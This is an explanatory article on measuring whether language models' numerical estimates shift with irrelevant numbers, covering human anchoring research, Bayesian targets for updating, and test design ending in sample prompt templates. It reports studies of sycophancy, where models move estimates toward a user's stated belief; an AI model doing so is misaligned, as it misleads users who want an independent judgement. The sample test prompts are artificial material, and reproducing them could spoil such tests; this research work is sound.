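# Testing whether a language model's numerical estimates shift with irrelevant numbers in the prompt

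## Anchoring in people and in language models

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to shift towards a number that came just before it. Psychologists described the effect in people in the 1970s. Language models' estimates of probabilities, prices, doses and other quantities often shift in a similar way. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question repeatedly and changing only the number that comes with it.

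Suppose an employee at an insurer asks a model how likely a warehouse roof of a certain age and type is to need replacing within five years. The first line of the request contains a ticket number, 12. A colleague sends the same request under ticket number 88. The model answers 20% to the first and 35% to the second, and the gap remains when both employees repeat their requests many times. The ticket number has affected the estimate, and the insurer will charge two customers different premiums for the same roof. Neither employee could notice this from a single answer, since both figures look reasonable. Asking again under the same ticket number would not help, because it would bias the new answer in the same direction. Someone who knew about the effect could exploit it by planting a number in a document the model will read.

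If the prompt replaces the ticket number with a note that a surveyor has inspected the roof and puts the chance at 88%, a model that still answers 20% is ignoring evidence. A good estimator has to ignore the ticket number and use the surveyor's figure, and a test that checks only one of these abilities can give full marks to a model that lacks the other. An anchor is a number in the prompt whose effect on the model's estimate is being tested. The ticket number is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the quantity being estimated, while the surveyor's figure is an informative number. The unanchored baseline is the model's answer to the same question with no anchor in the prompt.

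### Experiments on people

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100, the anchor. Participants first said whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors, here 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means no shift and 1 means a full shift. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

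An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward too little.

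Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments concerned probability estimates. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that the odds were nine to one that it was above (or below) the true figure. A second group saw the median of these values for each quantity and estimated the odds. Unbiased estimates would have been nine to one, but the median estimate was three to one. Tversky and Kahneman explained that the second group started from the stated value, or from even odds, and adjusted too little. If they are right, the form of a question can supply an anchor even when no irrelevant number has been added.

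Most later work keeps the two steps of the wheel experiment, a comparison question ("Is the true value higher or lower than X?") followed by an estimate. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes how a psychologist would set this up. A separate group answers the questions without anchors, and the experimenter sets the high and low anchors about one standard deviation above and below that group's mean. Each participant gets high anchors on some questions and low anchors on others, and a second version of the questionnaire swaps them so that a question's difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of its anchor. The instructions stress that a random device chose the numbers, because participants might otherwise reasonably take them as hints.

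Experiments that don't follow this pattern often leave that possibility open. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read about a rape case. Judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, even though a computer science student had played the prosecutor. In another study, estate agents valued a house higher when its listing price was higher. A listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents may have been partly right to adjust their valuations.

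### Which forms of anchoring hold up

Anchoring has replicated better than much of psychology over the past decade or so, though not in every form. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Anchoring, which they tested on four quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, was among the largest effects and was larger than in the original research. However, they left out the comparison question. They told participants that the true value was above or below the anchor, then asked only for an estimate. A true bound is relevant to the estimate, so this result is weaker evidence about irrelevant anchors than its size suggests.

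The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when nobody asks people to consider the number. In an experiment from 2008, 207 participants predicted what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. Those who read that the phone was called the P97 answered 58.1% on average, and those who read P17 answered 51.9%. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 6,826 people in *Many Labs 2*, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%. The difference fell from 0.30 standard deviations to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original experimenters had used paper in case the digits on a keyboard interfered, and the 11 sites that also used paper found no effect either. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) report three further studies that found no reliable effect of incidental numbers but a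 robust one under the standard procedure. They conclude that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the anchor.

The widest survey, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, is a meta-analysis that pools 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies. On average the anchor moved estimates by 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and the effect stayed large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Nearly 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average does not reliably predict the result of any one experiment. Effects were smaller or absent for incidental numbers, random numbers, and anchors on a different dimension from the estimate. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and found a moderate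 effect, smaller than the early reports.

Although the field's best-known experiment used a wheel of fortune, random numbers are among the weaker anchors. They do still shift estimates. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people watch a simulated slot machine produce a number from 1 to 1,000 and compare it with the size of an object in metres. They did this for 13 objects before estimating the size of any of them. Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised the estimates by about 234 metres, a little under a quarter of the distance between the anchors. Participants knew the range in advance and the numbers really were random, though Bahník concedes that some participants may not have believed this.

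Researchers also disagree about what makes the effect larger or smaller. Mussweiler and colleagues describe it as largely unaffected by incentives, warnings, expertise and the extremity of the anchor. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied many such conditions directly. More extreme anchors and mental load increased the effect, while debiasing attempts and anchors that were less informative about the answer reduced it. Participants who felt they knew more about the subject were also less affected. Incentives made little or no difference in this experiment, whereas the fifty-year meta-analysis associates them with smaller effects. The experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because studies that offer incentives also differ from other studies in many other ways.

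### Why people's estimates move

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable. This explanation fits absurd anchors better than plausible ones, which give people no reason to move. It also implies that people with less time end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this prediction in four studies with 898 participants. They propose discarding the present version of the model but keeping the general idea of adjustment.

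Mussweiler and Strack favour selective recall. To compare the African share of the UN with 65%, a person considers the possibility that it is 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as that Africa is huge and has more countries than one can remember. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes the estimate. Mussweiler and colleagues report that people who had compared the average price of a German car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes", and people who had compared it with a low figure were quicker with words such as "VW". FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, lists a single attempt to repeat that research, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, which failed. The metastudy's results also fit adjustment better than selective recall.

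A third account is that the anchor distorts the response scale. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres feels small, so they give a larger number for a tower they would otherwise have estimated at 300 metres, even though their impression of the tower hasn't changed. Bahník designed the slot-machine experiment to test this. Participants answered twelve other questions in metres between each anchor and its estimate, which should have reset the scale, but the anchors still shifted the estimates. Scale distortion may contribute when the estimate immediately follows the anchor, but it cannot easily explain an effect that persists after so many intervening questions.

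The remaining explanation is that people assume a speaker mentions a number for a reason. If an experimenter asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, a listener may infer that 2,000 miles is a plausible length. This can hardly explain why people anchor on numbers they believe are random, but it probably explains a good part of anchoring in ordinary life. It is also the only one of the four explanations in which shifting an estimate toward the number can be a correct inference.

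### How a language model produces a number

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits; depending on the model, 1250 may be one token or several. At each step the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

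p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If "20" is three times as likely as "35" at a temperature of 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5 and about 1.7 times as likely at 2. At a temperature of 0, by convention, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

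An anchor changes the scores a model gives to possible answers, and the temperature affects how much of that change a tester can see. For example, with ticket number 12 in the prompt, a model might answer "20" three times out of four and "35" otherwise, for an average of 23.75. If ticket number 88 made "20" only twice as likely as "35", the average would rise to 25. At a temperature of 0, the model would answer 20 with either ticket number, so the tester would see no shift. But if the two answers had started with nearly equal scores, an equally small change could have switched the answer from 20 to 35, making the anchor's effect look large.

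A model writes a number that spans several tokens from left to right, so the first token limits what the number can be. Once the model has written a 3, it can still finish with 30, 35 or 300, but not 28. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning becomes input for the next. The ticket number may have little influence if the model calculates its estimate from the roof's age and known failure rates, but reasoning that opens with the ticket number may let it affect the later steps as well. The written reasoning may omit things that affected the answer, so a ticket number that never appears in it may still have had an effect.

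Most models that people use have also gone through post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Post-training could strengthen anchoring by rewarding answers that use whatever the user has supplied, or weaken it by rewarding careful estimates. Finding out which has happened in a given model requires testing it.

A model's estimates can shift as people's do without having the same cause. A model that gives its number immediately doesn't write out a series of adjustments from the anchor, though one that reasons in writing may. Selective recall has a loose counterpart in models, because the anchor stays in the input and may make text that agrees with it more likely. Other possible causes have little to do with human judgement. Text is full of repetition, and networks trained on it learn to copy earlier tokens.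 The training text also includes many accounts of the wheel experiment, so a model that answers 45% after seeing 65 may be repeating a famous result, which would be no evidence of how it estimates the life of a roof.

The human findings on incidental numbers also cannot safely be assumed to apply to language models. A person can skip the ticket number at the top of a page, but a network processes every token in its prompt, so the failure of the P97 experiment does not show that a model will disregard a number in a header. Training might also teach a model to use such numbers, because in most of what people write, a figure next to a question has something to do with the answer. A network can learn that regularity without any notion of what a speaker intends. The habit will often improve its estimates, but it makes them worse when the number is irrelevant, as a ticket number is. To call a given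 shift an error, one therefore has to know how much evidence the number gave about the answer.

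## Deciding which numbers should change the answer

Before running a test, the tester has to decide how far each number should move the estimate. Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, gives an exact answer if the tester can say how uncertain the estimate was beforehand and how accurate the number's source is.

### The size of a correct update

Suppose a valuer's belief about the price of a house follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². This belief, held before any new number arrives, is the prior. A source then reports a figure x, which equals the true price plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance t². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a price θ after the report is proportional to the prior density of θ multiplied by the density of the report if θ is the true price:

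exp(−(θ − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2t²)

The best estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. At that point the derivative of its logarithm is zero, so (θ − m)/s² = (x − θ)/t², and solving for θ gives

θ = m + w(x − m), where w = s²/(s² + t²)

The estimate should therefore move by w(x − m), a fraction w of the distance between the prior mean and the report.

Suppose the prior for a house's value has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 50,000, and a surveyor reports 600,000. If the surveyor's error has a standard deviation of 50,000, the report's weight w is 1/2 and the estimate should rise to 550,000. If the error's standard deviation is 150,000, w is 1/10 and the estimate should rise to 510,000. If 600,000 came from a random-number generator instead, the estimate should stay at 500,000, because the generator was equally likely to produce that number whatever the house is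 worth.

If the less accurate surveyor had reported 400,000, the estimate should have been 490,000. The two estimates differ by 20,000 and the two reports by 200,000, so the anchoring index is 0.1, which equals w. This holds for any high report H and low report L, because the estimates differ by w(H − L), and dividing by H − L gives w. A rational estimator therefore has an anchoring index of w, and the index should be 0 only when the anchor is irrelevant. An index of 0.1 is an error if the anchor is a ticket number, correct if it comes from the surveyor whose error is 150,000, and much too low if it comes from the surveyor whose error is 50,000.

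The target also depends on what the estimator already knows. A valuer who knew the price to within 5,000 should give the more accurate surveyor's report a weight of about 1%, while a newcomer to the country whose own estimate had a standard deviation of 500,000 should give it 99%. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model's median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Bose described this pattern as mechanical in earlier drafts, but now gives equal weight to the possibility that using the only figure in the prompt is rational. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be more informative, but Bose has not yet run them.

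The formula for probabilities has the same form but uses counts instead of variances. Suppose the model's 20% estimate for the warehouse roof carries as much weight as records of 30 comparable roofs, and a surveyor has records of 10 more, 5 of which needed replacing within five years. The new records should get a weight of 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, which raises the estimate to 27.5%.

The formula assumes that the source's accuracy is known. If the surveyor with an error of 50,000 reported 5,000,000, it would give 2,750,000, but most people would suspect an extra zero. An estimator can allow for this by treating the source's reliability as uncertain too. If there is a 5% chance that the figure is unrelated to the house and could be anything up to 10 million, a report of 600,000 should still move the estimate by almost the full 50,000, but a report of 1,000,000 should leave it at 500,000. The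 correct index therefore falls as the reports become less believable. A tester can get an exact target by stating the spread of local prices and the source's usual error in the prompt, but the test then partly measures arithmetic.

### Grades of relevance

The numbers that users write range from plainly irrelevant to binding, and only some of them have a target that everyone would accept.

| Number in the prompt | Target for the anchoring index | Status |
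|---|---|---|
| Output of a random-number generator, declared as such | 0 | Clear |
| Incidental number, such as an invoice number | 0, or very close to it | Mostly clear |
| User's unsupported guess | Depends on what the user knows and wants | Disputed |
| Asking price | Depends on how sellers set prices | Disputed |
| Measured value | w, from the known error of the measurement | Clear |
| Prescriber's order | 1 for "what did the doctor order?" | Disputed for "what is the right dose?" |

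Numbers that carry no evidence are hard to choose. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, recommend neutral details such as "you are the 47th patient today" for experiments on doctors, and contrast them with a patient's own suggested diagnosis, which brings a specific disease to mind. Their other examples include an appointment scheduled three weeks ago and the clinic that made the referral. Both could carry some evidence, since clinics often see urgent cases sooner and different clinics may serve different patients. An invoice number can similarly hint at the size of a firm. Assigning such numbers at random makes them uninformative within the test, but the model can't take that into account unless the prompt mentions it.

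An asking price is evidence from someone with an interest in the outcome. As Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins point out, listeners cannot take information from a persuader at face value, and a weakly favourable argument may even backfire. An asking price can backfire in the same way. Suppose sellers in an area usually ask 50,000 more than a house is worth, give or take 50,000. A house worth 500,000 would then normally be listed at about 550,000, so an asking price of 520,000 should lower the estimate from 500,000 to 485,000, further from the number in the prompt. A tester who doesn't know the usual mark-up can say little about what the estimate should be. The size of the shift between a high and a low asking price is easier to judge, because a constant mark-up cancels out.

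When a number in the prompt is a measurement, the tester can work out how much it should change the answer, because instruments and surveys have known errors. Some measurements are inputs to a calculation and have a different unit from the answer. If a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram, changing the patient's weight from 70 to 80 kg should change the answer from 350 to 400 mg, and the tester should compare the model's answers with that calculation instead of using an anchoring index. Measured frequencies should also strongly influence probability estimates. Martínez and Martínez note that giving clinicians a disease's actual base rate as a reference point makes their estimates more accurate, because people tend to neglect base rates.

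A prescriber's order is partly an instruction. A model that fills in a medication chart should copy the order exactly, while a model that checks prescriptions should treat it as an expert's opinion that could be wrong. If the order is for 50 mg and the usual dose is 5 mg, averaging the two would be the worst response, since the result matches neither the prescriber's intention nor normal practice. The model should report the conflict, which a single index cannot score.

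Models do not always follow instructions consistently. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models to assume a given probability of heads for a coin, then showed them tosses that did not match it. No model revised the probability when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses. Four did when asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, although the two questions have the same answer.

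Repetition can make a number look better supported than it is. If two surveyors with independent errors of 150,000 both report 600,000, their reports justify an estimate of about 518,000, but two copies of one surveyor's report justify only 510,000. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when documents conflict, models prefer institutional sources to individuals and social media, but the preference reverses when the less credible source's claim appears several times.

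### The objection that people mention numbers for a reason

Some would say that these tests penalise sensible behaviour. People usually mention numbers for a reason, and a model is right to assume so. The same assumption probably explains part of human anchoring. A tester who plants an arbitrary number breaks this convention and then counts the resulting shift as an error.

Researchers usually address this by telling the model that the number is random, which removes any reason to infer something from it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions. The anchors were two-thirds of the true value and one and a half times it, and the prompt attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. When the prompt attributed them to the generator, the index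 was about 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b.

The objection does not justify the result for Qwen3-8B. Even if a model gave a 10% chance that the "random" number was really a hint, and would fully adopt a real hint, its index should be only about 0.1. The low figure for gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the numbers only because it knew the answers, which would fit Bose's results for the same model. Jhang varied the source of the number and Bose varied how much the model knew, so neither experiment shows what gpt-oss-120b does with a number declared to be random when it has no idea of the answer. Jhang also notes that a model that knows the right answer may reasonably ignore a "reliable" source that is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

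The objection is stronger when the prompt gives no hint of where a number came from. It is weaker when the number has a label, as the insurer's ticket number does, because a model that can explain what a ticket number is has enough information to disregard it. There is also some evidence that models give more weight to less informative sources. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) describes tests in which models that process images and text scored images after seeing an anchor. Three of the models saw the anchor in four wordings, and every wording shifted their scores. The wording that invoked other people's opinions generally had the weakest effect, weaker than a bare "X/10", even though other people's opinions are better evidence about an image than an unexplained number.

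### The dispute over users' guesses

A user who writes "I think it's worth about 600,000, what would you say?" has given a number that may or may not be evidence. Many tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a view because the user holds it, count any shift towards the user's opinion as a fault. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, so some shift may be correct.

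Their solution is to compare the user with somebody else. They asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person who believed the outcome would happen, and with the user stating the same belief ("I believe"). The questions concerned how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. All six models they compared shifted their estimates more in response to the user's belief than the third person's. The average extra shift would turn a probability of 50% into about 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

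The comparison isolates sycophancy only if the user and the third person are equally likely to be right. That is a fair assumption when the question is about a stranger's conversation, but someone asking about their own house probably knows more about it than a third person does, such as whether the cellar is damp. Atwell and colleagues also measure error by comparing the model's answer with the probability that follows from its own estimates under Bayes' rule. This benchmark leaves out the opinion, so a model that gave a well-informed user's opinion the right weight could still appear to be wrong.

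A good argument for ignoring even an informative guess is that the user may want a second opinion. Suppose a user guesses 600,000, with an uncertainty of 150,000, and the model's own estimate is 500,000, with an uncertainty of 50,000. The best combined estimate is 510,000. If the model answers 510,000 and the user thinks this is an independent estimate, the user may combine it with the original guess, counting the guess twice and arriving at 519,000. An independent answer of 500,000 would have let the user reach 510,000. However, a user who simply adopts the model's answer would be slightly better off if the model had answered 510,000.

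The right target therefore depends on what the user knows and what they will do with the answer, and most prompts leave both unstated. A tester can avoid the dispute by having the user ask for an estimate that disregards the guess, which makes the target 0, or by stating how the user arrived at the guess. A tester can also estimate t by collecting real users' guesses and comparing them with the true values. Without any of these, a shift towards a user's guess is weak evidence of a fault unless it is clearly larger than any plausible w.

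### Facts and hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to a fact and to a report of the same fact. Each question briefly described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In separate calls, the prompt included one more sentence, which a person had written to make the statement either more or less likely. This sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

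The experiment covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 scenes for each. When the prompt presented the new information as fact, probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The "Someone said" wording reduced this movement in 13 of the 15 cases, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and the small model Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction.

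Under the updating formula, hearsay should shift a probability somewhat less than a fact does, because an anonymous speaker is a less accurate source and so has a larger t. But the models applied this discount unevenly. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised its probabilities by 25.9 points after a supporting fact and 23.3 after a supporting report, but lowered them by 24.7 points after an opposing fact and only 16.5 after an opposing report. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did roughly the reverse, discounting supporting reports heavily and opposing ones not at all. A general distrust of anonymous speakers would not easily explain both patterns.

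Hearsay also made probabilities move in the wrong direction more often in the seven cases for which Jhang compares the rates. The rate rose from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2-7B. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Random variation may account for part of this, because noise can more easily reverse a smaller movement, and OLMo-2-7B's answers to identical prompts differed by 7.7 points on average. The experiment shows that models are sensitive to how a prompt presents its source, but not whether they discount hearsay by the right amount. The annotations give only the direction in which each sentence should move the answer, and Jhang makes no claim about the correct size.

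### Under-updating

A model under-updates when evidence moves its estimate less than it should. If the surveyor with an error of 50,000 reports 600,000 and the model answers 510,000, its index is 0.1 where the target is 0.5. Tests that use only irrelevant anchors cannot detect under-updating. People often under-update too. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag held 70% red chips and another 30%, and a sample of 12 chips from one of them contained 8 reds and 4 blues. The odds that the sample came from the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴ to 1, a probability of about 97%, but most people answered around 70%.

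Language models sometimes give new evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. Li and colleagues measured how firmly nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, held a belief based on 64 coin tosses. They showed each model the tosses, either one by one or as total counts, then added 16 new ones and used the change in its belief to calculate how many tosses' worth of weight it had given the original evidence. The correct answer is 64. The models' values ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were shown one by one and from 9 to 151 when they were shown as counts, and larger models were no closer to 64. The 16 new tosses should get about a fifth of the total weight. A model that treats the old evidence as 9 tosses gives the new ones nearly two-thirds, and a model that treats it as 151 under-updates, giving them about a tenth.

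Writing out their reasoning first largely corrected this in three of the models, which then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether shown as a list or as counts. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were also near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list. Li and colleagues also gave the models a report of the coin's probability of heads from a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55%. A rational observer would discount that report from the start and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six locally run models, only Qwen3-32B did both.

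One model can also show both faults in the same task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it the answer of a fictional adviser model with a stated accuracy. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.6 times the correct amount on average, while agreement raised it by about the right amount. Gemma usually switched even when its initial confidence was as high as 77% and the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But when the prompt displayed Gemma's first answer, the share of answers it changed after opposing advice fell from 85%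 to 39%, and its confidence in that answer rose even when the prompt contained no new information.

A model's deference to a user can offset its failure to use the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, a user's opinion on the same side as the evidence usually pushed it closer to the correct probability. They describe this as being right for the wrong reason. In Mistral 7B, the average error fell by 0.36 in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose by 0.08 when the model had already moved too far. Removing only the deference would make such a model's answers less accurate, because it would still underuse the evidence.

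## Writing the test questions and choosing the anchors

An anchoring test uses matched prompts that are identical except for the number whose effect the tester wants to measure. Testers can reasonably write these prompts in many ways, and the choice can decide the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one test, combining nine models, five questions, three system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. Each version used only one model and one question, so some of that spread reflects real differences between models and between questions. Even so, a tester who chose among the versions after seeing the results could have reported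 strong anchoring, no anchoring, or estimates that moved away from the anchor.

Vaccaro therefore recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan should give the exact model version and settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for discarding answers, and the number of earlier drafts the tester tried. Testers can still experiment with the wording on practice questions that they leave out of the final results.

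### Finding questions the model is unsure of

The most useful questions are those where the model has some basis for an estimate but can't recall the answer. They fall between known facts, for which Bose found an index of 0, and invented quantities, for which the index was about 1.

To find questions the model is uncertain about, a tester can ask each candidate question at least 20 times without an anchor, in several wordings, and keep those whose answers vary within a sensible range. Accuracy is a poor guide to uncertainty. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The tester should also select questions using only the unanchored answers, because dropping questions after seeing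 which anchors worked would bias the result.

Models are harder to compare when a question that is difficult for one may be easy for another. If two models get the same general-knowledge questions, the one that can answer more of them accurately will look more resistant to anchors, even if anchors shift its estimates just as much when it is uncertain. Invented cases reduce this problem if they include all the information needed for an estimate, such as a description of a house and its local market.

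### Setting the high and low anchors

Psychologists usually set anchors relative to the estimates people give without an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had one group estimate a set of quantities, then gave other participants anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. If the estimates follow a bell curve, these anchors lie about one standard deviation either side of the mean, the rule Mussweiler and colleagues describe. This puts anchors for questions about rivers and populations on a common scale, so a tester can pool the results.

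Using the 15th and 85th percentiles of earlier answers as anchors works less well with a single language model, whose answers often vary much less than those of a group of people. If a model answers 250 in 90 out of 100 attempts, both percentiles may be 250. The tester can instead get a high and a low anchor by multiplying and dividing the median answer by a fixed factor. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, did something similar with people, multiplying each participant's earlier estimate by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. The method suits models well because a model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier estimate, whereas people may remember theirs.

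A tester can also set the anchors at multiples of the true value, as Jhang did. Every model then gets the same anchors, but both anchors may fall on the same side of a particular model's unanchored estimate. If the true value is 600 and the model's unanchored estimate is 300, anchors of 400 and 900 are both above the estimate.

Multiplying a probability to get an anchor can give an impossible value, since 1.5 times 80% is 120%. The tester can multiply or divide the odds instead. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives even odds, or 50%, and dividing them by 3 gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10%.

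Random variation in the answers can hide a shift if the anchors are close together, but anchors that are far apart may be too implausible to affect the model's answers. Testing two distances instead of one makes it possible to check whether the index depends on the distance.

### Choosing how the anchor enters the prompt

A comparison question makes the model use the anchor in some way, but it also constrains the estimate. A model that has just written "lower than 50%" will usually give a figure below 50% to be consistent, so a wrong answer to the comparison can make the estimate wrong too. The tester should record both answers.

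An incidental number, such as a ticket number, is closer to ordinary use and tests whether the model can disregard a number nobody asked it to consider. A user's guess is also realistic, but people can disagree about how much weight it deserves, so the prompt has to settle this, for example by asking the model to disregard the guess.

The number can also come from an earlier turn of the conversation or from a retrieved document (text that a search system has added to the prompt). Both matter for models that work through long tasks, where the user may never see the number. AnchorBench, a test set that Jhang cites, compares plausible and irrelevant anchors across several such routes. A tester with limited time could use the comparison question, so that the results can be compared with other research, and the route that will be most common when the model is in use.

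The wording that introduces an anchor needs as much care as the anchor itself. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) used a template that lists anchors under the heading "hints". They warned the model that a hint may or may not be relevant, but also told it to make an educated guess based on the information provided. This instruction gives the model some reason to use the number, so a shift in its estimate is weaker evidence of a fault than if the prompt had called the number random.

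### Adding controls

The main comparison should be between the high-anchor and low-anchor prompts, because their wording is the same except for the number. A difference between their answers shows that the number had an effect, but comparing each with an unanchored baseline is necessary to see whether one anchor moved the estimate or both did. The baseline alone isn't enough, because anchored prompts also contain extra words, and a difference from the baseline could come from those words.

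To check that the model still uses evidence, the tester attributes the same two numbers to a reliable source. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. If only the random number comes with a comparison question, the tester cannot tell whether the source or the question caused a difference in the estimates.

At least one further version of the question should alter the facts enough that the answer has to change. A model may have good reason to keep its own estimate when the prompt gives a surveyor's figure, but not when the prompt says the roof has been condemned.

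### Three sets of matched prompts

The first set asks for the probability of an event. Suppose that the model's median unanchored answer is 25%, so that the anchors are 10% and 50%. Every prompt contains this text:

> A warehouse has a flat felt roof that is 14 years old. It has leaked twice, and the owner repaired both leaks. *(Added text goes here.)* What is the probability that the owner will have to replace the roof within the next five years? End your answer with one line in the form "Probability: N%", where N is a number from 0 to 100.

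| Version | Added text | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored baseline | None | Used for comparison |
| Random number, X = 10 or 50 | A random-number generator that has no connection with this roof produced the number X. Is the probability that the owner will have to replace the roof within five years higher or lower than X%? | The same answer for both values of X |
| Reliable source, X = 10 or 50 | A surveyor who inspected this roof yesterday put the probability at X%. Is the probability that the owner will have to replace the roof within five years higher or lower than X%? | A clearly higher answer when X is 50 |
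| Changed facts | An engineer has condemned this roof, and the owner must replace it by the end of this year. | Close to 100% |

The roof's age and the five-year period are also numbers that might influence the estimate, but they are the same in every version, so they cannot explain a difference between the answers.

The second set uses questions about the value of a house to compare several ways of introducing the anchor. The median unanchored answer is 500,000 pounds, and dividing and multiplying it by 1.25 gives anchors of 400,000 and 625,000 pounds.

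> A terraced house in a small English town has three bedrooms, a garden and an old kitchen. Similar houses in the town have sold this year for between 380,000 and 640,000 pounds. *(Added text goes here.)* What would this house sell for today? End your answer with one line in the form "Value: N pounds", where N is a single whole number.

| Version | Added text, with X = 400,000 or 625,000 | Correct response |
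|---|---|---|
| Unanchored baseline | None | Used for comparison |
| Incidental number | The file number for this request is X. | The same answer for both values of X |
| Retrieved document | A search for the address also returned this sentence: "A museum in Osaka has bought a bronze bell for X pounds." | The same answer for both values of X |
| User's guess | My guess is X pounds, but please disregard it and give me an independent estimate. | The same answer for both values of X |
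| Reliable source | An independent surveyor who inspected the house last week valued it at X pounds. | A clearly higher answer when X is 625,000 |
| Changed facts | The house has serious subsidence, and the buyer will have to spend 150,000 pounds on repairs. | Clearly below the baseline |

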